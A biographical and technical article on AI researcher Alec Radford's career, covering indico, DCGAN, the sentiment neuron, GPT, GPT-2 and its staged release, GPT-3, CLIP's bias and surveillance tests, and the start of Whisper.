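# Alec Radford's career: from Olin College and indico to OpenAI and independent research

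## How did Radford get from Olin College to OpenAI?

Alec Radford is an American artificial intelligence researcher who worked from 2016 to 2024 at OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. He is the first author of the papers on GPT and GPT-2, the language models from which ChatGPT descends, CLIP, which matches pictures with words, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. In machine learning, the first author is usually the main contributor. Bauman (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling him "a genius at the level of einstein" in *The People Are in the Computer*, a biographical essay for a digital-art magazine. Radford has no doctorate, and he did his first well-known research at a startup he had founded with fellow students. He rarely gives interviews, so most of the evidence about those years comes from friends, investors and his old school.

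### Some terms

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable settings called parameters, adds up the results and passes on the total. Researchers usually measure a network's size by its number of parameters. Training sets the parameters automatically, starting from random values. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network often gives good outputs for new examples too.

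In labelled data, a person has attached the desired output to each example, such as the word "cat" to a photograph of a cat. Labelling is slow and expensive, but unlabelled pictures and text are almost unlimited. Learning from unlabelled data is called unsupervised learning, and most of Radford's best-known work starts with it or something close to it.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These pieces, called tokens, are usually words or parts of words. The text itself contains the right answer, which is the token that comes next.

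### Olin College and indico

Radford moved from Texas in 2011 to attend Olin College of Engineering, near Boston. Olin has only about 400 students and gives them unusual freedom to design their own studies. *How a couple of Olin College students helped spark the AI chatbot* (Pressman, 2023), a Boston Globe article, reports that he met Slater Victoroff and Luke Metz there. Radford and Victoroff spent their nights on Kaggle, a website that posts data sets and offers prizes for the most accurate predictions. One contest asked entrants to predict students' test performance from their video game results.

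In the autumn of 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, began winning image-recognition contests. It was an early success for deep learning, which uses networks with many layers of units. Victoroff had dismissed the approach. "The war is over, deep learning lost," he told a professor, in a story Bauman retells. Radford believed in it, and as the two kept competing, deep networks outperformed Victoroff's older methods by so much that he gave in. The account comes from Victoroff himself and is unflattering to him, which is some reason to trust it.

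Their rankings were public, and companies began to call with contract work. In the spring of 2013 Rough Draft, a fund for student startups, gave the pair seed money and advised them to incorporate, according to *Continuum* (2016), the magazine of Radford's old school, Cistercian Preparatory School. That places the legal beginning of their company, indico, in 2013. Xconomy's *Indico CEO on the Existential Crisis in A.I. and Finding One's Path*, a profile of Victoroff from about 2016, also says he co-founded the company three years earlier. But *Slater Victoroff*, a page by the indico investor .406 Ventures, gives 2012. Perhaps the two began working together in 2012 and incorporated in 2013, though neither founder has confirmed this.

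Indico Data's *Alec Radford* (2025) names the company's four original co-founders as Radford, Victoroff, Madison May and Diana Yuan. Yuan, who became chief operating officer, was in the class of 2015 at Babson College, a neighbouring business school (Babson, 2016), although the usual story places all four in an Olin dorm room.

indico's product changed as the company grew. Xconomy's *indico Garners $118,000 Seed Financing* (2014) includes a description in which the company promises programmers that it will clean up their data sets and track how well their models run. By 2016 the product was a web service that analysed text and images. A marketing firm could use it to count positive and negative mentions of a brand, and a financial analyst could use it to sift hundreds of articles. Radford's job was research. May, by then the chief technology officer, told Cistercian Preparatory School that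 Radford could turn recent academic advances "into a form that industry could use".

In August 2014 the startup programme Techstars Boston accepted indico, and its founders left college instead of starting their final year that autumn. By mid-November they had raised another $3 million. Pressman writes that they dropped out of Olin. Bauman agrees about August 2014 but says Radford was a dropout only "for a time" and credits him with a bachelor's degree from Olin, without giving a date for any return. Radford did not comment for either article. His departure in 2014 is well supported, but without confirmation from him or the college, it remains uncertain whether he later finished the degree.

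### DCGAN

Once the money was raised, Radford began trying to get computers to make pictures, which had no obvious use to indico's customers. In January 2015 he posted blurry faces from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. By July he had moved to a newer method, the generative adversarial network, or GAN. Soumith Chintala, a researcher at Facebook's AI laboratory, replied with praise within a day of his first post about it. Metz joined indico that year after graduating, and Chintala became an adviser. In November the three published their results in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015), where they called their design DCGAN.

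A GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in 2014, consists of two networks with opposed training goals. The generator takes a list of random numbers (100 of them in DCGAN's bedroom model) and turns it into an image. The discriminator takes an image, either a real photograph or a product of the generator, and outputs its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Write D(x) for that estimate on a real image x, and G(z) for the image that the generator makes from random numbers z. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the average of

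log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z)))

and adjusts the generator to lower it. The two adjustments alternate. Each improvement in the discriminator exposes some flaw in the generated images, and the next adjustment of the generator reduces it. Nobody has to label anything, because the computer already has a record of which images are real.

In practice the contest often broke down. Many generators produced noise, or the same image whatever the random input. Earlier attempts to build large GANs from convolutional networks, the standard design for images, had failed. (A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture, so that one filter can pick out an edge or a texture anywhere in it.) Radford and colleagues ran into the same trouble. After trying many variants, they arrived at five rules:

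- Let the networks learn how to shrink and enlarge images. Standard designs shrank them with a fixed operation called pooling, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each patch. DCGAN uses filters with adjustable parameters for this.
- Use batch normalisation in both networks. It rescales the inputs of each unit to an average of zero and a variance of one. Deep generators would not start learning without it, but using it in every layer made training oscillate, so the authors left it out of the generator's output layer and the discriminator's input layer.
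- Remove fully connected hidden layers, in which every unit has a link to every unit of the layer before.
- In the generator, replace negative values with zero after each layer, except the last, where a smooth function keeps the output between −1 and 1.
- In the discriminator, shrink negative values (to a fifth of their size, in these experiments) instead of deleting them.

They also cut the size of each training step to a fifth of the usual value and lowered a momentum setting from 0.9 to 0.5. Several of the ingredients were other people's recent inventions. Radford and colleagues contributed the combination, which they found by experiment rather than from a theory of why GANs fail. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) ranks stable training as the paper's biggest contribution and calls DCGAN the first practical and scalable GAN. Some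 instability remained in longer runs, when part of the network sometimes collapsed into a single oscillating pattern.

The best-known images are of bedrooms. The training set held a little over 3 million photographs, and the generator might have simply reproduced them. To guard against this, Radford and his co-authors removed about 275,000 near-duplicates. They also showed samples generated after a single pass through the data, when the model had had little chance to memorise anything. When they moved in small steps from one random input to another, the rooms changed gradually, and in one series a blank wall turned into a large window. Sudden jumps would have suggested that the model had stored pictures. This evidence is indirect, because they did not search the training set for the closest matches to the generated images, reasoning that tiny shifts in a picture defeat such comparisons.

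They then tested whether different parts of the generator handled different objects. They marked 52 windows by hand in 150 generated bedrooms, identified 200 internal signals associated with windows, and switched them off. Most windows disappeared from newly generated rooms, often replaced by doors or mirrors. The layout of the rooms stayed much the same, but picture quality fell.

They trained a second model on about 350,000 faces cropped from web images and found that they could do arithmetic on its random inputs. When they took the inputs for a smiling woman, subtracted those for a woman with a neutral expression, and added those for a neutral man, the generator produced a smiling man. This was unreliable with single images, so they averaged the inputs for three examples of each kind. Researchers had already found similar regularities in numerical representations of words, where "king"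 minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

The paper was about representation learning as well as generating pictures. Radford and his co-authors wanted to know whether a network trained on unlabelled images had learned something useful for other tasks. They trained a DCGAN on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without using its labels. They then froze the discriminator, fed it images from CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten categories of small pictures, and trained a simple classifier on the discriminator's internal signals. The classifier sorted 82.8% of the pictures correctly. The best method based on clustering, an older unsupervised technique, reached 82.0%, and a more specialised method called Exemplar CNN reached 84.3%.

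The result was stronger where labels were scarce. On photographs of house numbers, with only 1,000 labelled examples, the same procedure had an error rate of 22.48%, compared with 23.56% for the best earlier method. A network of the same design trained only on the labelled examples had an error rate of 28.87%. That figure comes from a different held-out set, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the benefit came from the unlabelled images rather than the network's design. Radford later applied the same idea to text at OpenAI, in the work that led to GPT.

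### The Nvidia demonstration and the move to OpenAI

On 5 April 2016 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, showed the technique to a packed hall at the company's annual conference. *The NVIDIA GTC 2016 Keynote Live Blog* (Smith, 2016) described it as a demonstration from Facebook AI Research, in which a neural network trained on Romantic-era images drew landscapes. Kotaku Australia (2016) gave the method's name, deep convolutional generative adversarial networks (DCGAN). According to Pressman, Huang told the audience, "This is from Yann LeCun's laboratory." LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, led Facebook's AI research. Radford's colleagues at indico were watching online from their Boston office, but nobody on stage had named the company.

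Chintala, who did work for LeCun, has since given indico the credit it wanted. He told Pressman that the technology was "largely developed by Indico", with himself as an adviser. But the system shown on stage responded to words. According to The Next Platform's *OpenAI, Hyperscalers See GPU Accelerated Future for Deep Learning*, it painted an original scene from a term such as "beach". The DCGAN in the paper took only random numbers as input, so someone had extended it, and Facebook's researchers may have contributed more to the demonstration than to the underlying method.

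Victoroff told Pressman that the slight "was a really big reason why Alec left", because it convinced them that nobody would credit Boston with important work in AI. But Victoroff, a friend of Radford's, was recalling events from seven years earlier, and the dates may not support his account. OpenAI announced Radford as a recent recruit, in effect calling him the creator of DCGAN, in a notice that appears to date from 31 March 2016, five days before Huang's speech. If that date is right, the speech cannot have prompted Radford's decision, though it may well have soured the memory of leaving.

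Graham Brooks, a partner at .406 Ventures, gave Pressman a different reason, which was that Radford's research was going to need far more computing power than a Boston startup could buy. Brooks was also speaking with hindsight, and the billions of dollars he mentioned belong to a later period. But computing power was already short in 2015, when the DCGAN paper thanked Nvidia for donating a single graphics processor. Radford also had a personal link to OpenAI through Goodfellow, the inventor of GANs, whom the paper thanks for advice and OpenAI's notice lists alongside Radford.

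Radford told his school's magazine in 2016 that joining OpenAI was "a role kind of similar to joining a graduate program". OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, only a few months old. Metz left for Google, and Victoroff stayed in Boston with indico, which continued to sell data analysis to insurers and other companies.

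## How did his first experiments at OpenAI lead to GPT and GPT-2?

At OpenAI, Radford turned from images to language. According to Steven Levy's history of the company in Wired (September 2023), his first experiment there was a language model trained on two billion Reddit comments, and it failed. OpenAI had announced a similar project. In August 2016, Nvidia delivered a $129,000 computer with eight graphics processors to the laboratory, and Engadget's *Elon Musk's OpenAI will teach machines to talk using Reddit* (2016) reported that the researchers would use it to train a chatbot on nearly two billion Reddit comments. The article does not mention Radford, but the data and date are consistent with Levy's account. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the creators of AlexNet, expected progress from size alone, saying "we'll just increase the size of the model."

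The failure did not harm Radford. In *The Story Behind ChatGPT*, Yao (2023) quotes Greg Brockman, another co-founder, as recalling that the leadership was happy for Radford "to do whatever he wanted while we were off to investigate serious projects". For his next attempt, Radford chose a much narrower kind of text, Amazon product reviews. Levy attributes this choice to OpenAI's limited computing power, but Radford and his co-authors also had a scientific reason.

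### The sentiment neuron

Researchers had already tried to learn general-purpose representations of sentences from unlabelled text. One method from 2015, skip-thought vectors, trained a network on novels to predict the sentences before and after a given one. It did worse than specialised systems on practical tasks such as judging whether a review was favourable. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) suspected that this was partly because novels have little in common with reviews of consumer goods. They therefore trained their model on over 82 million Amazon reviews written between 1996 and 2014.

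Their model was a recurrent network, which processes text one step at a time and keeps a running summary. Each step was a single byte, which in English text is usually one character. The summary consisted of 4,096 numbers, one for each unit. After every character, the network updated these numbers and gave a probability for each possible next character. Training took a month on four graphics processors and covered the data once. The network received no labels marking reviews as good or bad.

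The researchers then tested the network much as Radford had tested DCGAN, by freezing it and training a simple classifier on its internal signals. The classifier predicted whether each labelled review was positive or negative from a weighted sum of the values of the network's 4,096 units at the end of the review. The fitting method penalised large weights in a way that pushed the weights of unhelpful units to zero, and the researchers noticed that surprisingly few units kept nonzero weights. One of these tracked sentiment almost by itself, with a value that rose after words like "best" and fell after words like "horrendous".

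On film reviews from the website IMDB, a simple cut-off on this one unit classified 92.30% correctly. Using all 4,096 units raised that only to 92.88%, so nearly everything the network had retained about sentiment was in that single unit. A strong older method trained on labelled reviews had reached 91.87%, and the best system of the time, which combined labelled and unlabelled text, had reached 94.09%. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, the full set of units scored 91.8%, beating the previous record of 90.2% set by a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), it matched an earlier convolutional network with only 11 labelled examples and the record holder with 232, although both had trained on 6,920.

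This correlation did not prove that the network used the unit when it wrote. To test that, the researchers fixed the unit's value at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. At 1, it produced text such as "Best hammock ever!" At −1, it produced complaints about blank packages and wasted money. The control was imperfect, and one of the "negative" reviews opens with "Great little item" before complaining that it was hard to attach to a crib. The researchers thought this might be because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

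Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the concept ended up in one unit. They thought sentiment probably helps prediction, because the next words of a review depend heavily on whether its writer is pleased. The equations of this type of network may also make it more likely to store a concept in a single place. A later re-examination, *Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2025), urges caution in reading meaning into single neurons, and cites evidence that relying on easily interpretable ones may be a sign of overfitting, or fitting the training data too closely.

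The 2017 model was narrow. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and ended at 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a method that only counted short phrases. It did badly at judging whether two picture captions had similar meanings. On long documents, it seemed to give too much weight to the last few sentences.

Sutskever and his co-authors nevertheless wrote in the announcement that the effect was probably "a general property of certain large neural networks" trained to predict what comes next. According to Ross Andersen in The Atlantic (2023), Sutskever thought a model trained on more varied language might map many more structures of meaning, and in time become a core component of a superintelligence. This was a large extrapolation from one unit in a model of shopping reviews, but it implied that the next steps were broader text,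 a bigger network and a better design. The design arrived within months.

### GPT

In June 2017 Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, a network for translating between languages. A recurrent network has to squeeze everything it has met into one running summary. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token and lets each token draw directly on the others, through an operation called attention. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update one token, it compares that token's query with the key of every token i it may draw on, and turns the results into weights:

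weight of token i = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all those tokens)

Here d is the length of the lists, and q·kᵢ is large when the query and key match well. The token then receives the average of the values v, weighted by these numbers. In "The trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", the token "it" can take most of its information from "trophy", no matter how many words are between them. Computers can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, so training is much faster.

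Radford told Levy that he made more progress in two weeks with the transformer than in the previous two years. In June 2018 he published the result with Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Sutskever, as *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. The model later became known as GPT, for generative pre-trained transformer. It had 117 million parameters in 12 layers. It used only the half of Google's design that produces text, in which a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

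Training had two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learned to predict the next token in a large body of books. That means adjusting its parameters to raise the sum, over all positions in the text, of

log P(token | the tokens before it)

with up to 512 tokens in view. This took about a month on eight graphics processors. In the second stage, fine-tuning, training continued on a much smaller set of labelled examples for one particular task, usually for only three passes. The 2017 model had stayed frozen while a simple classifier worked from its outputs. Fine-tuning changes every parameter in the network.

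Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google had already trained recurrent networks on unlabelled text and then adapted them in 2015, and Radford's 2017 paper cites their work. GPT combined this approach with the transformer, long stretches of continuous text, and a way of using one network for many tasks with almost no changes.

The GPT paper says the model was trained on over 7,000 unique unpublished books from a collection called BookCorpus. "Unpublished" is misleading, since *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) traces the collection to Smashwords, a website for self-published authors, and describes it as all the free English books there of more than 20,000 words. The original collection listed 11,038 books, but many were duplicates. Novels were an odd choice for Radford, who had written a year earlier that a model trained on romance and fantasy could not be expected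 to capture the exact sentiment of a review. Fine-tuning partly answered that objection by letting the network adjust to the style and subject of each task.

Many tasks have inputs with several parts, however, and a language model takes only a single run of text. Radford and his co-authors therefore rewrote every task as text. A reading test, for example, might have a passage about a girl who misses her bus and walks to school, a question about how she got there, and four possible answers. For each answer, the program makes a string consisting of a start marker, the passage, the question, a separator, the answer and an end marker. The network processes each string separately, and a small added layer turns the network's internal signals at the end marker into a score. The program converts the four scores into probabilities that add up to one, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the right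 answer. To test whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers joined the two with a separator. To judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, they fed in both orders, since neither sentence naturally comes first.

GPT set new records on 9 of 12 data sets. It scored 86.5% on choosing the right ending for a short story, against 77.6% for the best earlier system, and 59.0% on RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese school pupils, against 53.3%. It did worse than an older system on a small test of logical inference with about 2,500 training examples, scoring 56.0% against 61.7%. In October 2018 Google overtook GPT with BERT, a transformer in which tokens draw on both earlier and later text. BERT scored 80.5 on the GLUE collection of language tests, against 72.8 for GPT.

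The paper's comparisons between versions of the model have aged better. Removing pretraining lowered the average score across tasks by 14.8 points, while replacing the transformer with a recurrent network lowered it by 5.6. Pretraining therefore accounted for more of the gain than the transformer did, at least for a model of this size.

In another experiment, which foreshadowed GPT-2, the researchers tried the pretrained model on several tasks without any fine-tuning. To classify a film review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Results were modest but improved steadily as pretraining went on, so the model was learning to do these tasks to some extent from predicting text alone.

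### GPT-2

Radford and Jeffrey Wu, another OpenAI researcher, started from that observation when building the next model, GPT-2. They were equal first contributors to its paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, written with Rewon Child, David Luan, Dario Amodei and Sutskever. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, describes GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. The largest of its four versions had 1.5 billion parameters.

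They argued that a system built for one task learns P(output | input), but a general system has to learn P(output | input, task), because the same article could be summarized or translated. Ordinary language can describe the task too, so the task, input and output can all be written as text. Web pages contain many accidental examples of tasks, such as a writer quoting a French phrase and then giving the English. A model that predicts such pages well enough must learn something about translation. Testing a model on a task without giving it any training examples made for that task is called zero-shot testing.

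This required far more varied text than novels. Large public scrapes of the web existed, but much of their content was unintelligible. Radford and Wu's team went back to Reddit, this time to collect the pages that users linked to rather than their comments. They took links only from posts with at least 3 "karma", Reddit's tally of votes, on the assumption that somebody had found those pages worth reading. This gave them 45 million links, which they reduced to about 8 million pages and 40 gigabytes of text by extracting the text, removing duplicates and taking out Wikipedia. They excluded Wikipedia because many tests draw on it, so the training data might otherwise have contained the answers. They called the dataset WebText. An episode of the podcast The Journal, in a transcript on Podchaser, gives its size as 45 million websites, which is the number of links before this processing.

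Without any fine-tuning, the largest model set records on seven of eight standard tests of language modelling. The announcement gives these results, among others:

| Test | GPT-2 | Previous record | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to (Winograd Schema Challenge) | 70.70% | 63.7% | over 92% |
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63.24% | 59.23% | over 95% |
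| Filling in a missing common noun in a children's book | 93.30% | 85.7% | 96% |
| Filling in a missing name in a children's book | 89.05% | 82.3% | 92% |

Summarising shows how zero-shot testing worked. The researchers added "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article. The abbreviation stands for "too long; didn't read", and people online put it before a short version of a long post. WebText, the model's training data, contained this pattern, so the model could be expected to continue with a summary. It generated 100 tokens one at a time, choosing each at random from the two most likely options. The researchers used the first three sentences as the summary.

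These summaries looked right but often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. On the usual measure, which counts words and phrases shared with a human summary, they barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. But the score dropped by 6.4 points when the researchers left out "TL;DR:", so the hint did affect the model's output.

GPT-2's results on other tasks were similarly mixed. It scored 55 out of 100 on a test of conversational questions about a passage, which matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. The best trained systems scored near 89. When it had no passage to consult, it answered 4.1% of factual questions exactly right. Its translations from English into French were worse than a crude word-by-word method's. It did better from French into English, scoring 11.5 points on the standard scale, compared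 with 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations. Even that score was unexpected, because the team had filtered non-English pages out of the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

Most people were surprised by GPT-2's writing, which could stay coherent for a page or more. OpenAI disclosed that it had chosen its published samples by hand. About half of the attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but the model often did poorly on technical ones. Its faults included repetition, sudden changes of topic and descriptions of impossible events, such as fires burning under water. Radford told VentureBeat that the model performed better the more context it had, and that even capitalisation helped. The paper also reported that the largest model had still not fitted WebText as closely as it could, which suggested that a larger one would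 do better.

### The staged release

OpenAI did not publish the full model in February. Its announcement listed possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and admitted uncertainty about whether it was right. The model came out in four steps over nine months:

- On 14 February 2019 OpenAI released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and the research paper, but not the data or the training code.
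- In May it released the version with 355 million parameters, and a large set of outputs from all four versions to help researchers build detectors.
- In August it released the version with 774 million parameters.
- On 5 November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion.

(OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later corrected its count.)

Many researchers objected to OpenAI withholding GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Zachary Lipton, of Carnegie Mellon University, argued on his blog that GPT-2 was solid but ordinary progress, which the press had portrayed as dangerous. Critics also pointed out that others could rebuild the model because OpenAI had described the method. OpenAI had acknowledged this from the start, and replied that withholding the model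 would at least limit who could rebuild it at first and give people time to discuss the consequences.

Others did rebuild GPT-2. In OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues mention that Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated the model and decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues accept that secrecy was no longer workable once the smaller versions were out.

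The report's main evidence on misuse came from public forums, where Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing it but taking no significant action. They attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the original announcement, so the warning had probably drawn some of the attention. The people involved showed little technical understanding. Governments and organised criminals are much harder to observe, and the researchers did not claim to have ruled out misuse by them. Research partners at Cornell University found that each increase in model size made the text more convincing to people by a smaller amount, which weakened the case for withholding the largest version.

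None of this shows whether the delay prevented any harm. The full model was unavailable for most of the period under study, so a lack of misuse could mean that the caution worked or that there had been little to fear. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes the debate over GPT-2 and that some researchers still supported staged release.

Radford put his name to GPT-2's release policy as well as to the model, signing both the February announcement and the May update. The follow-up report lists its 15 authors in descending order of contribution, with Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell first and Radford seventh. It also includes a guest lecture he gave at the University of California, Berkeley, among OpenAI's talks about GPT-2 and its release.

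## What did he work on at OpenAI after GPT-2?

After GPT-2, Radford was first author of two other well-known OpenAI papers, on CLIP (2021) and Whisper (2022). He shared equal credit for both with Jong Wook Kim, another OpenAI researcher. He also contributed to projects that other people led, including GPT-2's successor, GPT-3.

### GPT-3, scaling laws and DALL·E

The GPT-2 results had suggested that a larger model would do better, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) measured by how much. It found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing used for training, which means that each doubling of a given factor cuts the error by about the same proportion. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-millionfold range. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research. Radford, eighth of ten authors,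 helped write the fast transformer code and build the text datasets.

GPT-3 put the idea to use. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, had 31 authors, and Radford came 29th. His place in the list is a poor guide to his share, since Dario Amodei, who designed and led the research, is also among the last three. The paper's statement of contributions is more useful. It credits Radford with these things:

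- He originally demonstrated that few-shot learning occurs in language models.
- With Ben Mann, he collected and filtered the training data, removed duplicates and checked for overlap with the tests.
- He showed that weight decay, which pulls parameters slightly towards zero during training, was beneficial.
- He advised on language processing, suggested tasks, put the results in context and was one of ten people who wrote the paper.

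The paper is mainly about few-shot learning, in which a user gives the model several worked examples, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by a new English sentence. The model continues the pattern by translating the new sentence, without any change to its parameters. On the test of conversational questions where GPT-2 had scored 55, GPT-3 scored 81.5 without examples and 85.0 with several.

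The team also filtered the training data. They trained a classifier to distinguish WebText and other curated text from raw pages in Common Crawl, a public scrape of the web, and kept mostly pages that the classifier rated highly. They also tried to delete passages that appeared in the tests. A bug left long documents such as books unfiltered, and retraining would have cost too much, so the team dropped several tests, including the children's book test on which GPT-2 had set records. Radford returned to filtering training data after he left OpenAI.

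He had a smaller role in DALL·E, which generates images from written descriptions. Aditya Ramesh was the first author of its paper, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), and Radford was the sixth of eight. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), DALL·E had 12 billion parameters and was trained on 250 million text-image pairs.

### CLIP

In 2021 most image-recognition systems still learned from a fixed list of categories. A network trained on ImageNet's standard list can only choose among its 1,000 categories, and adding another means collecting and labelling more pictures. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) asked whether captions from the web could replace those labels, as web text had replaced task-specific examples for GPT-2.

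The researchers present CLIP as a simplified version of ConVIRT, a method others had developed for medical images. The main difference was scale. Earlier systems of this kind had trained on one or two hundred thousand images, while Radford and Kim's team collected 400 million pairs of images and texts. To find them, the team drew up 500,000 search terms, mostly from Wikipedia, and collected up to 20,000 pairs for each.

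They first trained a network to write each image's caption word for word. It learned slowly because the text people put beside pictures varies so much. A simpler system that predicted which words would appear, but not their order, learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times as fast. The team then made the task easier still by training the network only to match captions to images, which was another four times as efficient.

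Training works as follows:

1. The computer takes a batch of 32,768 images with their captions.
2. One network, the image encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers. Another, the text encoder, turns each caption into a list of the same length.
3. The computer compares every image with every caption in the batch. The score is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower when they diverge.
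4. It converts each image's scores into probabilities that add up to one, and does the same for each caption's scores across the images.
5. It adjusts both encoders to raise the probability of the true pairs, which pulls their lists together and pushes the others apart.

For one image, with a score s for each caption, step 4 is

P(caption j) = exp(sⱼ / τ) ÷ (sum of exp(s / τ) over all captions)

where τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the probabilities favour the highest score. Suppose that a batch has only three captions, that the photo shows a dog on a beach, and that τ is 0.1. With invented scores, one stretch of training might have this effect:

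| Caption | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog running on a beach | 0.30 | 67% | 0.40 | 93% |
| A cat asleep on a sofa | 0.20 | 24% | 0.10 | 5% |
| A bowl of tomato soup | 0.10 | 9% | 0.05 | 3% |

The penalty for this photo, −log P(true caption), falls from 0.41 to 0.08. In the real system, training also adjusts τ.

CLIP can sort pictures into categories it was never given as labels. The user writes each category as a caption, such as "A photo of a dog.", and the program picks the caption with the highest score. The wording matters because a category name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, includes both the bird and the construction machine called a "crane". Putting the category names into full sentences, and averaging over 80 different sentences, raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 5 points. Two of the test collections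 lacked usable category names, and according to a joking footnote, Alec "learned much more about flower species and German traffic signs" than he had expected.

CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training examples. That matched the original ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015 trained on all of them, though the best systems trained on labels had reached 88.4%. The best earlier zero-shot result was 11.5%, but CLIP used far more data and probably over 1,000 times the computing power, so the improvement is weak evidence about the method itself.

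The more original finding was that CLIP coped better with unfamiliar pictures. Networks trained on ImageNet do much worse on other pictures of the same objects, such as sketches or video frames. Zero-shot CLIP narrowed this gap by up to 75%. The researchers then used ImageNet's labels to train a classifier on CLIP's internal signals. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven other image collections fell slightly, so much of the apparent improvement in vision came from adapting to ImageNet. Radford and colleagues could not say how much of CLIP's robustness came from the captions, the variety of the data or the lack of tuning.

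CLIP also had clear weaknesses. It was poor at counting objects and telling aircraft models apart, and its accuracy was close to chance when judging the distance to the nearest car. It scored 88% on handwritten digits, worse than a simple classifier working directly on the pixels, because its training data contained almost no similar images. The researchers concluded that CLIP avoided the problem of unfamiliar data by training on so much that little was unfamiliar, which they called "a naive assumption". They estimated that zero-shot CLIP would need about 1,000 times more computing to match the best specialised systems. They admitted to checking test results repeatedly during development, which a true zero-shot setting would not allow.

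#### Bias and surveillance

Because anyone can invent categories for CLIP, the team tested it with harmful ones. They ran 10,000 photographs of faces through it, offering labels for race and gender alongside "animal", "gorilla", "thief", "criminal" and similar terms. CLIP put 4.9% of the images into a non-human category. The rate was about 14% for images of Black people and under 8% for every other group. CLIP also put 16.5% of images of men and 9.8% of images of women into categories related to crime.

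These results depended heavily on the choice of labels. CLIP assigned 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9 to a criminal or non-human category, but this fell to 4.3% when the researchers added the label "child". Whoever chooses the categories therefore has a large influence on the harm, though adding a label does not remove the associations the network has learned.

The team tested CLIP for surveillance on 515 images from security cameras. CLIP chose the right description 91.8% of the time, but only 51.1% when the options included a close alternative, such as a car of a different colour. It was near chance at spotting small details, such as a person standing in a corner. It also named 59.2% of celebrity photographs correctly from 100 possible names, and 43.3% from 1,000, using only what it had learned from web captions. Radford and colleagues thought CLIP had limited appeal for common surveillance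 tasks, because better specialised systems existed. They were more concerned about unusual tasks that had no existing system, because CLIP could be used for them without collecting training data.

OpenAI released CLIP's code and trained models. Ramesh and four other OpenAI researchers then built the company's next image generator, DALL·E 2, on CLIP's representations. Radford did not co-author the 2022 paper on DALL·E 2.

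### Whisper

Radford and Kim next applied the lesson about unfamiliar data to speech recognition. According to their acknowledgements, the project began with a conversation on a hike to a waterfall. Speech-recognition systems had already beaten people on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings, but made many more errors than people did on other recordings. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) argued that the LibriSpeech comparison was unfair to people, because a person takes the test without having practised on LibriSpeech, while the machine has usually trained on hundreds of hours of it.

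They therefore trained Whisper on as many kinds of recording as possible and tested it on collections left out of training. They gathered 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. One of the larger earlier combined datasets of carefully transcribed speech had 5,140 hours. About 117,000 of Whisper's hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired speech in other languages with English translations.

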